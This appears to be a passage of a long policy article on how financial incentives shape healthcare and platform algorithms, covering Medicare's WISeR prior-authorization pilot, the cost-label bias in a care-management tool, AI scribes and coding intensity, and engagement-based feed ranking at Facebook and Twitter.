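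In Texas, by contrast, the state's vendor, Cohere Health, approved about 62 percent of requests on first submission and 84 percent after physician review, according to PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States*, which cites Washington Post Intelligence. Out of 100 requests, Cohere's physicians thus approved 22 of the 38 that did not pass at first. At $450 each, those approvals cost the company up to $9,900 in possible payments. This is some evidence that a vendor paid a share of the savings does not refuse every doubtful case, though it does not show that the remaining 16 refusals were correct.

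CMS could have paid for the same work without rewarding refusals. A vendor that earns $450 per refusal and refuses 16 of every 100 requests earns $7,200. A flat fee of $72 per request would provide the same income whatever the vendor decided. It would also encourage quick, careless reviews, but would give the vendor no reason to prefer careless refusals to careless approvals.

### Why 92 percent is the wrong yardstick

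In reporting EFF's lawsuit, Healthcare Dive compared the Texas figures with those for Medicare Advantage, where insurers fully or partly approved 92 percent of requests. Medicare Advantage plans require approval for many kinds of care, including some they nearly always allow, while CMS chose the pilot's services because it suspected that many requests for them were unjustified. The gap therefore does not by itself show that WISeR's vendors are stricter.

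The mix of services alone can produce such a gap. An imaginary insurer approves 95 percent of 900 routine requests and 65 percent of 100 requests for suspect services, which gives an overall approval rate of 92 percent. If the same reviewers applied the same standards to only the suspect services, their approval rate would be 65 percent.

Traditional Medicare's older prior authorization programme also covers a short list of services, and it refused 22.5 percent of requests in KFF's earlier analysis. The final refusal rate of 16 percent in Texas looks lenient by comparison, while Virtix's looks strict. The services still differ, so it would be fairer to compare the pilot with the same services in states outside it.

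All six vendors work under the same formula, although benchmarks and discounts vary by state. The formula alone therefore doesn't explain why one vendor refused more than half its requests and another refused about a sixth. Differences in software, staff, local billing habits or willingness to risk a penalty could all contribute.

### Delay, and software that was not ready

Doctors and patients complained about delays as much as refusals. CMS expects an answer within three days, but according to EFF, one request went unanswered for 83 days. Washington's hospitals said that procedures they had typically completed within two weeks now took four to eight weeks, according to a letter from the Office of Senator Cantwell (2026). The Spokesman-Review reported that Virtix acknowledged late responses in the early weeks and blamed an unexpectedly high number of requests.

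Bill Curry, a 65-year-old cattle farmer in rural Oklahoma, drove two and a half hours every quarter for years to get an injection in his spine. Tahir (2026) reports in *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* that when Curry arrived in February, he learned he needed approval first. He had to return about a month later, so one injection took ten hours of driving.

Official response times can leave out part of the wait. After the vendor decides, a Medicare contractor issues a tracking number that the doctor needs to submit the claim. Virtix says this takes another 48 to 72 hours, so a vendor that meets the three-day target can still leave a doctor waiting six days. In a letter to CMS, the Office of Representative DelBene (2026) objected that the agency's reported times seemed to cover only the vendor's part of the wait.

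CMS privately warned four of the six vendors by letter during the first three months. *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear* (Hanson, 2026) summarises the letters, which EFF obtained and published in October.

| Vendor and state | Date in 2026 | Problem that CMS raised |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Genzeon, New Jersey | 6 February | 459 cases awaiting a decision letter, some for 23 days |
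| Innovaccer, Ohio | 20 February | Online portal still not working after an extended deadline |
| Zyter, Arizona | 27 February | No decision letters sent to doctors or patients |
| Virtix, Washington | 17 March | Blank or incomplete letters, and "denial patterns that raise questions" |

CMS demanded a corrective plan from Innovaccer and threatened to withhold its payments. Genzeon took responsibility and said it had fixed most causes of its backlog. Zyter blamed a rushed start and said that its technical problems had not affected clinical review. Hanson notes that the letters do not establish that patients lost care they needed.

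The payment formula does not easily explain most of these problems. A vendor earns nothing from a request it has not answered, so a backlog of 459 cases delays its income as well as the patients' treatment. Innovaccer's plan is even harder to reconcile with a wish to refuse requests. About a month before the launch, Innovaccer told CMS that its software was unfinished and that it would approve every prior authorization request until the software was ready. It would earn nothing from those approvals under the formula. It said that CMS had refused to postpone the launch and that "auto-affirming is the only path available".

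The formula may still contribute to delay because it pays so little for speed. For a vendor with 1,000 paid refusals at $450 each, the difference between the best and worst quality scores is $45,000 a quarter. At $200 an hour, that would pay for 225 hours of a clinician's time, or less than six weeks of full-time work. A vendor could find it cheaper to accept the lower score than to hire enough staff to clear a large backlog.

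CMS later ordered Virtix to submit a corrective plan for answering too slowly, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *CMS Slaps Its Own A.I. Contractor in Controversial WISeR Program*, a critical account from July. The law firm Parker Poe points out in *CMS Enforcement Action Heightens Scrutiny* (2026) that the agency's findings concerned Virtix's timeliness, not the accuracy of its AI. The order shows that CMS will act against a vendor that is late, but it remains to be seen whether CMS would act as firmly against a vendor that answers on time but makes wrong decisions.

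### The case for the pilot

The pilot responds to the incentive to overtreat that comes with fee-for-service payment. CMS's founding notice, *Medicare Program; Implementation of Prior Authorization for Select Services* (2025), cites an estimate that waste accounts for 25 percent of US health spending. That figure covers the whole health system, so it gives little indication of how many requests for the listed services are unjustified. CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* lists pain, bleeding and infection among the harms of unnecessary treatment that the pilot should prevent. It also cites past cases in which doctors gave patients costly implants they may not have needed.

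Paying vendors from savings also has an advantage. A contractor whose pay covers only its costs has little reason to look hard for waste, while a WISeR vendor earns nothing unless it finds some. The pilot excludes emergency care and applies existing coverage rules. Some doctors' representatives have been fairly positive. The Texas Medical Association's *WISeR Online Prior Auth Process for Original Medicare Shows Promise* reports Cohere's statement that it approves most online requests in real time.

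Skin substitutes are the most striking example of the spending CMS wants to control. Traditional Medicare spent $509.6 million on them in 2019 and $10.3 billion in 2024, when they made up 83 percent of spending on the pilot's services. Federal inspectors had reported unusual billing patterns and several cases of fraud.

But most of that growth came from higher prices, which prior authorization does not change. KFF calculated that the average cost per service rose from $2,300 to $21,200, while the share of patients who received skin substitutes almost doubled. In January 2026 CMS separately set a fixed national price, which it expects to cut spending on these products by nearly 90 percent. The pilot covers skin substitutes only in states whose Medicare contractor has a specific coverage rule for them.

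The price cut should also shrink the vendors' reward, because CMS adjusts the benchmark to current prices. At a net share of 15 percent, a vendor would earn $3,180 for refusing a $21,200 treatment, but only $318 if the treatment's price fell by 90 percent.

Without skin substitutes, the case for large savings is weaker. Medicare spent about $2 billion nationally on the other listed services in 2024, only 6.6 percent more than in 2019. About a fifth of the patients who used the pilot's services lived in the six states, which suggests roughly $400 million a year in spending there. If vendors blocked 16 percent of that spending, as in Texas, Medicare would save about $64 million and, at a 15 percent share, pay the vendors nearly $10 million of the savings. KFF expects the pilot to have a modest effect in its first year, but CMS may add services and states. EFF found a June 2025 planning document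 with cancer treatment, MRI scans and air ambulances among the options. Delays and wrongful refusals could do much more harm for those services than for the ones on the current list.

### Congress and the pilot's future

Four Democratic senators asked GAO whether CMS should have sent Congress the notice that set up the pilot before the pilot began. The health department, which includes CMS, replied that the notice was only guidance. On 12 May 2026 GAO concluded that the notice was a rule, because it imposed new requirements on doctors and could change the outcome of claims, and that CMS therefore had to submit it to Congress. GAO ruled only on procedure and did not assess whether the vendors' refusals were correct.

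The decision let opponents use a special procedure for overturning federal rules. In July the Senate voted 50 to 46, along party lines, against taking up a resolution to repeal the pilot. Opposition in the House was bipartisan. In June the Republican-led Appropriations Committee approved a spending bill that would bar federal money for WISeR or any similar programme in traditional Medicare. The committee had also adopted such a ban in September 2025, but Congress left it out of the final law.

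The 2026 bill also stalled, and Congress passed a temporary spending law that left the pilot running. As of early December 2026, the pilot is still operating in all six states. The temporary law expires on 11 December, so opponents may try to add the ban to its replacement. If they fail, they will have another chance after 3 January, when Democrats take control of both chambers.

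## Can a clinical algorithm serve whoever pays without anyone intending it?

In WISeR, CMS wrote the vendors' financial interest into a formula, but clinical software can also come to favour a payer without a formula or an instruction. A developer may pick a label because billing records already contain it, or a hospital may buy whichever product brings in the most money. The best-documented example of a badly chosen label is a tool that selected patients for extra care.

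### A tool that predicted cost

Many American health systems run care-management programmes, which give patients with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so health systems use software to find the patients who need them most. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined one widely used commercial tool. They had access to its inputs, scores and objective, which outsiders rarely see together.

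The study covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white primary care patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015, all of them insured. The tool calculated a risk score from each patient's insurance claims for the previous year, but did not use their race. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for the programme. It referred those above the 55th percentile to their own doctors, who considered whether the programme would help.

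At the cut-off for automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, 26.3 percent more than the white patients' average of 3.8. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than white patients with the same score. The researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of the selected group from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

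A developer could have tested the tool for racial bias and found almost none. One common test asks whether people with the same score R have the same average outcome Y, whatever their race:

E[Y | R, Black] = E[Y | R, white].

The developer trained the tool to predict total medical spending, and the hospital used the prediction as a measure of need. Black and white patients with the same score had similar costs the next year ($5,147 and $4,995, respectively, at the median score), but their levels of illness differed.

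### Why cost understates need

Suppose two patients are equally ill and each needs $10,000 of care next year. The first gets all of it. The second can't easily take time off work, misses appointments and gets only $6,000 of care. A model that predicts both costs perfectly will rate the second patient as much healthier. If the programme takes everyone with a predicted cost above $8,000, it takes the first patient and leaves out the second. A patient who gets only 60% of the care they need would have to need more than $13,333 of care to qualify.

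In the hospital's records, Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Their costs were lower for surgery and specialists but higher for emergency visits and dialysis. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several causes, including poverty, distrust of the health system and the way doctors treat Black patients. Leaving race out of the data did not help, because the claims already reflected how little care a patient had received.

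Doctors corrected little of the tool's bias, though insurers often point out that a physician makes the final decision. Black patients made up 19.2 percent of those who enrolled. The share would have been 18.3 percent if the hospital had drawn patients at random from those with similar scores, and 26.9 percent if doctors had picked the patients with the worst predicted health at each score.

### What a different label changes

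The researchers then trained three models in the same way on the hospital's data, changing only the label. For the 3 percent of patients each model ranked as highest risk, the table shows their share of costs and illness and how many of them were Black. Avoidable costs here are the costs of emergency visits and hospital stays.

| Label | Total costs | Avoidable costs | Active chronic conditions | Black patients in group |
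| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The illness model nearly doubled the Black share of the group but found fewer of the most expensive patients. That share, 26.7 percent, is well below the 46.5 percent in the simulated swap, which used patients' actual health rather than a prediction of it. Later accounts sometimes confuse the two results. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), for example, says that changing the label raised the share to 46.5 percent.

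The tool's manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million of its own patient records and confirmed the bias. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. The manufacturer and the researchers then tried a label that combined predicted health with predicted cost, which reduced the excess by 84 percent, to 7,758.

### Was the payer's interest at work?

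A clinical algorithm can arguably serve whoever pays without anyone intending it. The patients studied by Obermeyer and colleagues were enrolled in risk-based contracts, under which a health system gains or loses money depending on what its patients' care costs. The system therefore has to manage spending, and care that a patient needs but never gets adds nothing to that year's costs. Obermeyer and colleagues call the manufacturer's choice to predict cost reasonable, partly because the programme was meant to reduce costs. When the Society of Actuaries compared ten widely used risk-prediction tools in 2016, it also judged them by how well they predicted cost.

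But cost was also the easiest label to obtain, because every insurance claim includes an amount and health has no single measure. Academic groups and non-profit hospitals built similar tools, and the manufacturer helped look for a fix once it saw the results.

The retraining experiment gives another reason to doubt that self-interest explains the choice of label. Care-management programmes save money mainly by preventing emergencies, while increasing spending on primary care and help at home. A hospital that cared only about savings should therefore have preferred the avoidable-cost label. That model's highest-risk group accounted for 21.5 percent of emergency and hospital costs, compared with 18.7 percent for the total-cost model, and would also have included more Black patients. The total-cost label, which was the one in use, was worse for patients and probably for the payer too, although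 a programme could not have prevented every emergency or hospital stay.

So convenience better explains the choice of label, and payer influence in the strict sense may have been small. A developer with no stake in the result could easily have chosen the same one. But insurers' need to track their spending had already determined which data were convenient.

### Cost labels since 2019

Obermeyer and colleagues hoped that the manufacturer would include a better label in a later version, but their paper reports only the trial. The law did not force a change at the time. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* notes that the tool complied with privacy law and broke no regulator's rules.

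Researchers have since worked on ways to detect a bad label. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) proposes a test that can show that an algorithm is not predicting what its developers intended. The test draws on the principle in psychological testing that a measure of one trait should not turn out to measure a different one. A tool may pass every comparison between groups and still fail this test, in which case the developers need to reconsider the problem they set it. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) allows for illness and cost as separate outcomes when it weighs a tool's accuracy against its fairness.

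*RISED* (2026), a framework for checking medical AI before a hospital uses it, requires a tool's ranking of patients to have a correlation of at least 0.70 with their clinical need. The measure of need must be independent of the label, make sense to a clinician and come from outside the model's input data, so a cost model can't be checked against cost. But if a hospital has no suitable measure, the framework treats the result as a warning, not a failure. A hospital that holds only billing data could therefore still use a cost-based tool.

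Replacing cost with illness does not fully solve the problem, because doctors must diagnose an illness before anyone can count it. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) points out that poor care also leads to missed diagnoses. In the two-patient example, the patient who misses appointments may have fewer recorded conditions as well as lower costs. Hospitals and insurers also earn money by recording diagnoses, which is another weakness of using them as a label.

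### How a diagnosis becomes a payment

American doctors bill most office visits at a level, up to 5, that depends largely on how complex the patient's problems are. The doctor's note has to support the level. If level 3 pays $90 and level 4 pays $130, a doctor who manages two chronic illnesses but writes about only one may lose $40.

Hospitals usually receive a single payment for each admission, based on the patient's diagnosis-related group (DRG). Secondary diagnoses can move the patient into a higher-paying tier of the same group. For example, a hospital may earn more for a birth if the mother's record also includes anaemia from blood loss.

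In Medicare Advantage, some diagnoses raise a member's risk score, which increases the monthly payment to the plan. Dai, Kvedar and Polsky (*Policy brief*, 2025) explain that the doctor who records the diagnosis gains only if the plan's contract shares the extra revenue.

Each of these systems pays more for sicker patients so that nobody loses money by treating them, but it also pays more when the same patient has a fuller record.

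### How a scribe can come to favour fuller coding

An AI scribe listens to a medical visit and drafts the note for the doctor to check. Some scribes also suggest billing codes, and hospitals can buy separate software that searches the finished record for diagnoses to bill. Dai and colleagues cite evaluations in which scribes reduced doctors' burnout and mental workload.

Estimates of the time they save vary widely. *Emergency Department-Centered Digital Health Transformation*, a review, cites a study in which doctors spent 13.4 fewer minutes on records for every eight hours of scheduled patient time. Peterson Health Technology Institute's *Administrative AI* (2026), a report on a workshop of hospitals, insurers, vendors and officials, puts the saving at about two hours per doctor per year. If the lower figure is right, a hospital would struggle to justify the subscription on time savings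 alone.

Vendors therefore also sell scribes as a source of revenue. In July 2025, the vendor Ambience Healthcare said its platform "drives revenue-cycle performance". Another, Doximity, gives doctors its scribe for free. Dai and colleagues argue that free transcription pushes vendors to compete on what happens afterwards, including how well the note supports higher billing.

A hospital can favour higher billing just by choosing between products. Suppose it tries two scribes that doctors like equally and that each cost $3,000 a year per doctor. The first leaves billing unchanged. With the second, 3 of a doctor's 60 weekly visits move from level 3 to level 4, which brings in an extra $40 a visit, or $5,520 over 46 weeks, so the hospital keeps the second. If one of those three visits did not really qualify for level 4, the hospital could not tell from the trial's accounts. This is the drift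 by selection described earlier, and it can happen without anyone wanting a false bill.

Allison Oakes, chief research officer at the analytics company Trilliant Health, says that these tools follow billing rules better than people do and may push the limits of those rules. "It all just depends on how they're tuned, more or less," she said in TechTarget's *How AI scribes are shifting coding intensity reimbursement*. A doctor must still approve the note, but is more likely to notice a mistake about the patient than to ask why the draft mentions a third, minor illness.

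### What happened to billing after scribes arrived

The most careful estimate comes from the University of California San Francisco. *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity* (Holmgren, Fenton and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.2 million visits between January 2023 and April 2025 to 1,565 doctors, 698 of whom adopted a scribe. It compared changes in billing among adopters with changes among the other doctors over the same weeks, measuring billing in relative value units, the points from which Medicare calculates a doctor's fee.

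Adopters billed 1.81 more units a week (95 percent confidence interval 0.86 to 2.75), worth about $3,044 a year per doctor at Medicare's 2025 rates. Insurers did not deny a larger share of the adopters' claims.

Only part of this increase can reflect fuller coding. UCSF reports that billing rose 5.8 percent and visits rose 2.8 percent, so roughly half of the extra revenue came from seeing more patients. The rest came from higher billing per visit, and the study could not establish whether doctors did more for each patient, recorded their work more accurately or exaggerated it. The doctors chose whether and when to use a scribe, so those who expected to benefit may have adopted it first.

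Vendors' own figures are much higher. The Peterson institute cites a case study of a hospital system that used a scribe from the company Suki. Level 4 visits rose by 7 percent, level 5 visits by 5 percent, and revenue by $1,004 per provider per month. Over a year, that is about four times the UCSF estimate. Vendors have good reason to publicise the customers that gained the most, so the UCSF figure is probably a better guide to what an ordinary hospital can expect.

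Trilliant Health's *Increased outpatient coding intensity following hospital adoption of AI-enabled scribing* examined six large health systems that had publicly adopted AI scribes. According to HLTH (2026), it used national claims from 2018 to 2024 and found that the share of new-patient visits billed at the two highest levels rose by 12 to 20 percentage points in all six. However, Trilliant had earlier found that billing levels rose in every outpatient setting between 2018 and 2023. Without a comparison with similar hospitals that did not use scribes, it is impossible to say how much of the rise in the six systems the software caused.

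Insurers have published the largest estimates. In *Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability*, Wennberg, Fressin and colleagues (2026) analysed hospital claims for the Blue Cross and Blue Shield insurers from April 2022 to March 2025. The share of admissions coded as complex rose 13 points, from 46.8 to 59.8 percent, at the tenth of hospitals with the fastest growth, compared with 4.2 points at the others. Wennberg and colleagues attribute about a fifth of one year's 9 percent rise in inpatient costs per member to more intensive coding.

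By September 2026, the insurers' association put the added cost at about $942 million over two years, according to *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs. Billing companies disagree* (LaPointe, 2026). The March analysis did not record which hospitals used AI. It linked AI to the rise in coding only by timing, noting that the rise came while hospitals were adopting scribes and coding software. The American Hospital Association, whose members gain from the higher payments, calls the insurers' accusations "unsubstantiated" in its *Fact Sheet* (2026).

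### Illness that doctors once missed

Vendors and hospitals reply that the software records real illness. Busy doctors leave out long-standing conditions and understate how complex their decisions were. Trilliant adds that some may have billed too low for fear of breaking the law against false claims. If so, part of the increase corrects earlier underbilling.

The insurers' data on anaemia after childbirth allow a rough check. Wennberg and colleagues chose this diagnosis because heavy blood loss often requires a transfusion, which appears reliably in claims. They compared hospitals where diagnoses had risen by more than 30 percent with hospitals where they had not.

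| Maternity admissions | April–June 2022 | January–March 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fast-growing hospitals: anaemia recorded | 4.0% | 12.3% |
| Fast-growing hospitals: transfusion | 0.8% | 1.2% |
| Other hospitals: anaemia recorded | 7.9% | 8.2% |
| Other hospitals: transfusion | 1.1% | 1.1% |

The fast-growing hospitals initially recorded anaemia in a much smaller share of admissions than the others. They recorded 5 cases for every transfusion, while the others recorded about 7, so they may have been missing real cases. Catching up would explain a rise to around 8 percent of admissions, but the share reached 12.3 percent. By 2025 they recorded about 10 cases per transfusion. The additional cases were probably less severe, but they could still be genuine, since doctors can treat milder anaemia with iron instead of a transfusion.

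One insurer audited maternity records at a hospital system where the diagnosis had risen from 2.9 to 23.5 percent of maternity admissions. Fewer than 20 percent of the cases it reviewed met established clinical criteria. This is the strongest evidence of false or exaggerated coding, but the insurer chose an extreme hospital system and used its own doctor to judge the cases. The audit is weak evidence about an average hospital, and it does not show that AI software suggested the diagnoses.

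Even accurate coding can bring a hospital money it has not earned. Suppose insurers pay $8,000 for an ordinary birth and $12,000 for a complex one, because the patients whom hospitals used to code as complex needed about $4,000 of extra care. Software then finds mild anaemia in patients who need only $500 of extra care, and their births are now coded as complex. Every new diagnosis is true, yet the hospital gains $3,500 on each because the higher rate was based on the old, incomplete records. Settling the dispute over whether hospitals are exaggerating would therefore not settle whether insurers are paying the right amount.

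It also leaves open whether the hospital's interest changed the software. Measuring payer influence would require comparing scribes chosen for their financial return with scribes chosen by a health system that earns nothing from extra codes, which none of these studies did. Researchers at the University of Minnesota School of Public Health plan to use Medicare claims to separate the effect of extra visits from that of more intensive coding, which would answer part of the question nationally.

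### The same diagnosis from the plan's side

In ordinary commercial insurance, a fuller note costs the insurer money, but in Medicare Advantage it can earn the insurer money. Suppose the government pays a plan $1,000 a month for a member with a risk score of 1.0, and a newly recorded diagnosis adds 0.2 to the score. The plan receives another $2,400 a year. If the same note lets the doctor bill one visit at a higher level, the plan pays out an extra $40.

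A company may therefore challenge a diagnosis on a hospital's bill for a commercially insured patient but welcome the same diagnosis in a Medicare member's record. The estimates by Wennberg and colleagues cover only commercial insurance, where fuller coding costs insurers money.

Health plans looked for diagnoses long before AI scribes existed. Dai and colleagues cite evidence that home visits to assess members' health and reviews of old records raised risk scores and payments. Scribes make the search cheaper because they work during visits that would happen anyway. At Riverside Health in Virginia, the number of diagnoses per visit that count towards risk scores rose by 14 percent, according to the scribe's vendor.

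The government already reduces payments to offset intensive coding, but a uniform reduction does not affect all plans equally. If it cuts every score by 6 percent, a plan that records 10 percent more illness still ends up with scores 3.4 percent higher, while a plan that changes nothing loses 6 percent. The reduction therefore gives the second plan a reason to start searching for more illness to record as well.

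More complete records can also help patients. A doctor who sees kidney disease listed may choose a safer drug or order a test sooner, but the payment comes whether or not the plan or the doctor acts on the diagnosis. Fuller records would also affect the remedy for cost labels. If only some hospitals use scribes, a model trained on the number of recorded conditions would rate their patients as sicker than equally ill patients elsewhere. Poorer hospitals are less likely to have the software, so the new label could repeat some of the old bias.

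### Hospital software against insurer software

Insurers have responded with software of their own. Since October 2025, Cigna has automatically lowered many level 4 and level 5 claims by one level unless the record clearly supports them, according to Dai and colleagues. Other insurers compare a doctor's billing levels with those of similar doctors. Some insurers have paused or withdrawn such policies after doctors and state regulators objected. Legislators in Missouri and Indiana introduced bills in 2026 to restrict automated reductions.

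Hospitals and insurers also use AI against each other in prior authorization. Hospitals use it to draft requests and appeals, and insurers use it to sort them and help decide them. Several participants at the Peterson Health Technology Institute workshop described "bot wars", in which automated replies multiply the messages about a single request. Its report estimates that each round costs the insurer $40 to $50 and the provider $20 to $30.

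AI can make each round of authorization cheaper without reducing the total cost. If one round costs the two sides $70 together and AI halves that to $35, they save money only if the number of rounds less than doubles. Three rounds in place of one would cost $105. The institute found no evidence yet that AI had reduced the overall cost of authorization, including the price of the software.

Hospitals and insurers both have reason to describe themselves as losing. *Hospitals say they're losing the AI billing war* (Emerson, 2026) reports hospitals' complaints alongside insurers' figures that suggest the opposite. In private, the two sides apparently agree on more. Caroline Pearson, who directs the Peterson institute, told Trang (2026) that investors, insurers and providers all thought it clear that scribes increase coding intensity. That agreement does not extend to whether the extra codes are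 justified.

Hospitals without the software may lose income even if everyone codes honestly. Suppose half of an insurer's hospitals adopt scribes and bill 6 percent more for the same patients. The insurer's costs rise by 3 percent, so it lowers all its rates by 2.9 percent. Adopters then earn 2.9 percent more than before, and the others earn 2.9 percent less. If the others also adopt scribes and the insurer cuts rates again, every hospital returns to its original income but now pays for software. No hospital gains by dropping its scribe, because it would bill lower codes at the same reduced rates.

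Small, rural and independent hospitals are the least likely to have such tools. Automated reductions may hurt them in another way, because a doctor who treats a complex patient but types a short note gives the insurer's software little evidence to justify a high level.

Patients and employers pay for much of the contest between providers and insurers. A patient who owes 20 percent of each bill pays $8 more when a visit moves from $90 to $130, and premiums rise when insurers expect higher bills. Axios' *How AI is making health care even less affordable* (2026) reports that the consulting firm PwC expects employers' medical costs to grow 9 percent next year and names providers' AI documentation among the largest causes. In Medicare Advantage, taxpayers fund the higher payments until the government adjusts them. Patients also wait while the two sides exchange messages.

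Some of the conflict is avoidable. Optum, a UnitedHealth company, worked with the Cleveland Clinic to test a tool that handles authorization for prescriptions. Optum reported 68 percent fewer denials for missing information and 88 percent fewer appeals. These are the company's own results. Better paperwork also cannot resolve a disagreement over whether a patient needs a drug.

Dai and colleagues propose that hospitals judge scribes on clinical results and how well the clinic runs, instead of on higher billing levels. They also suggest checking random signed notes against recordings of the visit. Most participants at the Peterson workshop preferred to change the prices. One option is to pay less for level 4 and level 5 visits at practices whose billing suddenly rises. That would spare hospitals without scribes, but it would penalise a practice whose billing rose only because it began recording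 its patients' illnesses correctly after years of undercharging.

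## Whose interest do ranked feeds and search results serve?

Developers of the care-management tool predicted cost partly because every insurance claim already included it. Social networks, online shops and streaming services are similarly tempted to predict clicks, because they record every click but rarely learn whether people were glad they clicked. They also have far more posts, products and songs than anyone could browse, so their software decides what people see first. The order partly reflects what users like, but it can also reflect what makes money for the platform, its advertisers or its sellers.

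### How a feed ranks posts

For each post it could show, the software predicts how likely the user is to take various actions, such as liking it or commenting on it. It multiplies each probability by a weight, adds up the results and puts the posts with the highest scores at the top:

score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ,

where pᵢ is the predicted probability of action i and wᵢ is its weight. In April 2023 Twitter's software predicted ten kinds of engagement, including replying, retweeting and lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes, according to Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*.

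A model learns the probabilities from past behaviour, but people at the company choose the weights. In this invented example, a like has a weight of 1 and only the weight on comments changes.

| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a comment | Score if comments weigh 2 | Score if comments weigh 30 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Friend's holiday photo | 20% | 1% | 0.22 | 0.50 |
| Attack on a political party | 5% | 4% | 0.13 | 1.25 |

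The photo ranks first until the weight on comments passes 5, and then the attack ranks first. The user's tastes and the predictions are the same in both cases. The formula also counts an angry comment the same as a friendly one unless the company tells them apart.

### Why time and activity are worth money

Most social networks are free to use and sell users' attention to advertisers. Facebook earned nearly all of its 2020 revenue of $86 billion from advertising, according to Hagey and Horwitz's *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (2021).

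Suppose a reader sees one advertisement every two minutes, and advertisers pay $5 per thousand views. If the reader stays three minutes longer each day, the platform earns another three quarters of a cent. Across 100 million readers, that comes to $750,000 a day, or about $274 million a year.

Comments and posts bring in no money directly, but they give other people something to come back and read. A platform can therefore profit from an argument that both participants regret. People also spend more time on a platform they enjoy, so a rise in use does not by itself show that the platform has put its own interest ahead of theirs.

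### Facebook's new weights in 2018

In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, said he was changing the goal of the company's product teams from helping people find relevant content to helping them have "more meaningful social interactions" (Fortune, 2018). Internal documents that Hagey and Horwitz obtained for the *Wall Street Journal* describe the point system behind this goal. A like earned one point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text earned five, and a significant comment or message earned 30. Facebook then adjusted the points according to whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers.

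Facebook asked more than 69,000 users in five countries which kinds of feedback they found meaningful, according to a report carried by the television station KEYT. The respondents cared more about whom they interacted with than about the type of interaction.

The company also had a commercial motive. Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and employees feared that people would eventually stop using Facebook. Zuckerberg told the public that he expected people to spend less time on the site, and they did. But in tests in August 2018, the change slowed the fall in comments and mostly increased the number of people who used Facebook each day.

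A company can gain by accepting less time from each user if more users stay. Suppose 100 people each spend 50 minutes a day on a site, and 10 of them will leave within a year. The remaining 90 will spend 4,500 minutes a day there. If a change cuts each person's time by 5 percent but only 2 people leave, the total is 4,655 minutes. Facebook's decision is therefore evidence that a platform will give up short-term engagement to keep its users, but not that it will give up profit.

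In Facebook's own surveys in the summer of 2018, many users said their feeds had become worse. The company's data scientists wrote that "misinformation, toxicity, and violent content are inordinately prevalent among reshares". One Polish party's social media team told Facebook that the change had led the team to shift from an even split of positive and negative posts to 80 percent negative.

Some of this evidence came from people with a stake in the algorithm. Jonah Peretti, the head of the publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that it was rewarding divisive posts, but BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen 13 percent in the first half of 2018. In Spain, a security company counted 43 percent more insults and threats on public political pages over 15 months. That period followed clashes over Catalan independence, which could have made people angrier whatever Facebook did.

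Facebook's response to a proposed fix is the best evidence that its own interest influenced the ranking. The formula gave extra points to posts that people were likely to share or comment on further down a chain of reshares. Early tests showed that reducing this boost limited the spread of false content, and in spring 2020 Facebook reduced it for civic and health information. When staff proposed extending the change to other subjects, Zuckerberg was open to testing it. But according to a memo by the team's leader, he would not launch it "if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact". MSI stood for meaningful social interactions. Facebook was thus deciding whether to launch changes based partly on how they affected these points, even though its surveys had given it reason to doubt that the points measured what users valued.

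Facebook disputed this account of its motives. Nick Clegg, then its head of global affairs, accused the newspaper of "deliberate mischaracterizations" in *What the Wall Street Journal Got Wrong* (2021). A spokesman said that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before platforms like Facebook existed. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, said that people will exploit any optimisation and that a dedicated team worked to limit the damage. Facebook also kept changing the weights. By September 2020 an emoji reaction earned at most two points, according to *How Facebook Fills the Feed*, a summary of leaked documents.

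### What Twitter showed people and what they wanted

Angry posts may appear at the top of a feed because the ranking favours them or because the user follows angry people. To separate the two explanations, Milli and colleagues studied 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. For each user, they compared the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement ranking would have shown with the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. A browser extension collected the ranked tweets while hiding them from view, and the users then rated all the tweets in random order without being told which set each came from.

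Tweets in the engagement-ranked set expressed more anger than those in the chronological set, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents, by 0.24 standard deviations. If the ratings followed a bell curve, a ranked tweet of average hostility would be more hostile than about 59 percent of the chronological tweets. The ranked tweets also made users feel slightly worse about their political opponents.

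Users were asked whether they wanted to see more tweets like each one. They rated the ranked set 0.06 standard deviations higher overall than the chronological set, but rated its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower than those in the chronological set. Twitter's own experiments had found that the engagement ranking made people spend more time on the platform, so on politics the ranking helped the company while showing users less of what they said they wanted. For tweets as a whole, it appears to have helped the company and, to a small degree, users.

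The gap could mean that the ranking exploits impulses people would rather resist, or that people read political fights willingly and don't like to admit it. The study cannot fully distinguish between these explanations. It also left out advertisements and covered each person's feed at only a single moment. Its participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in a national survey.

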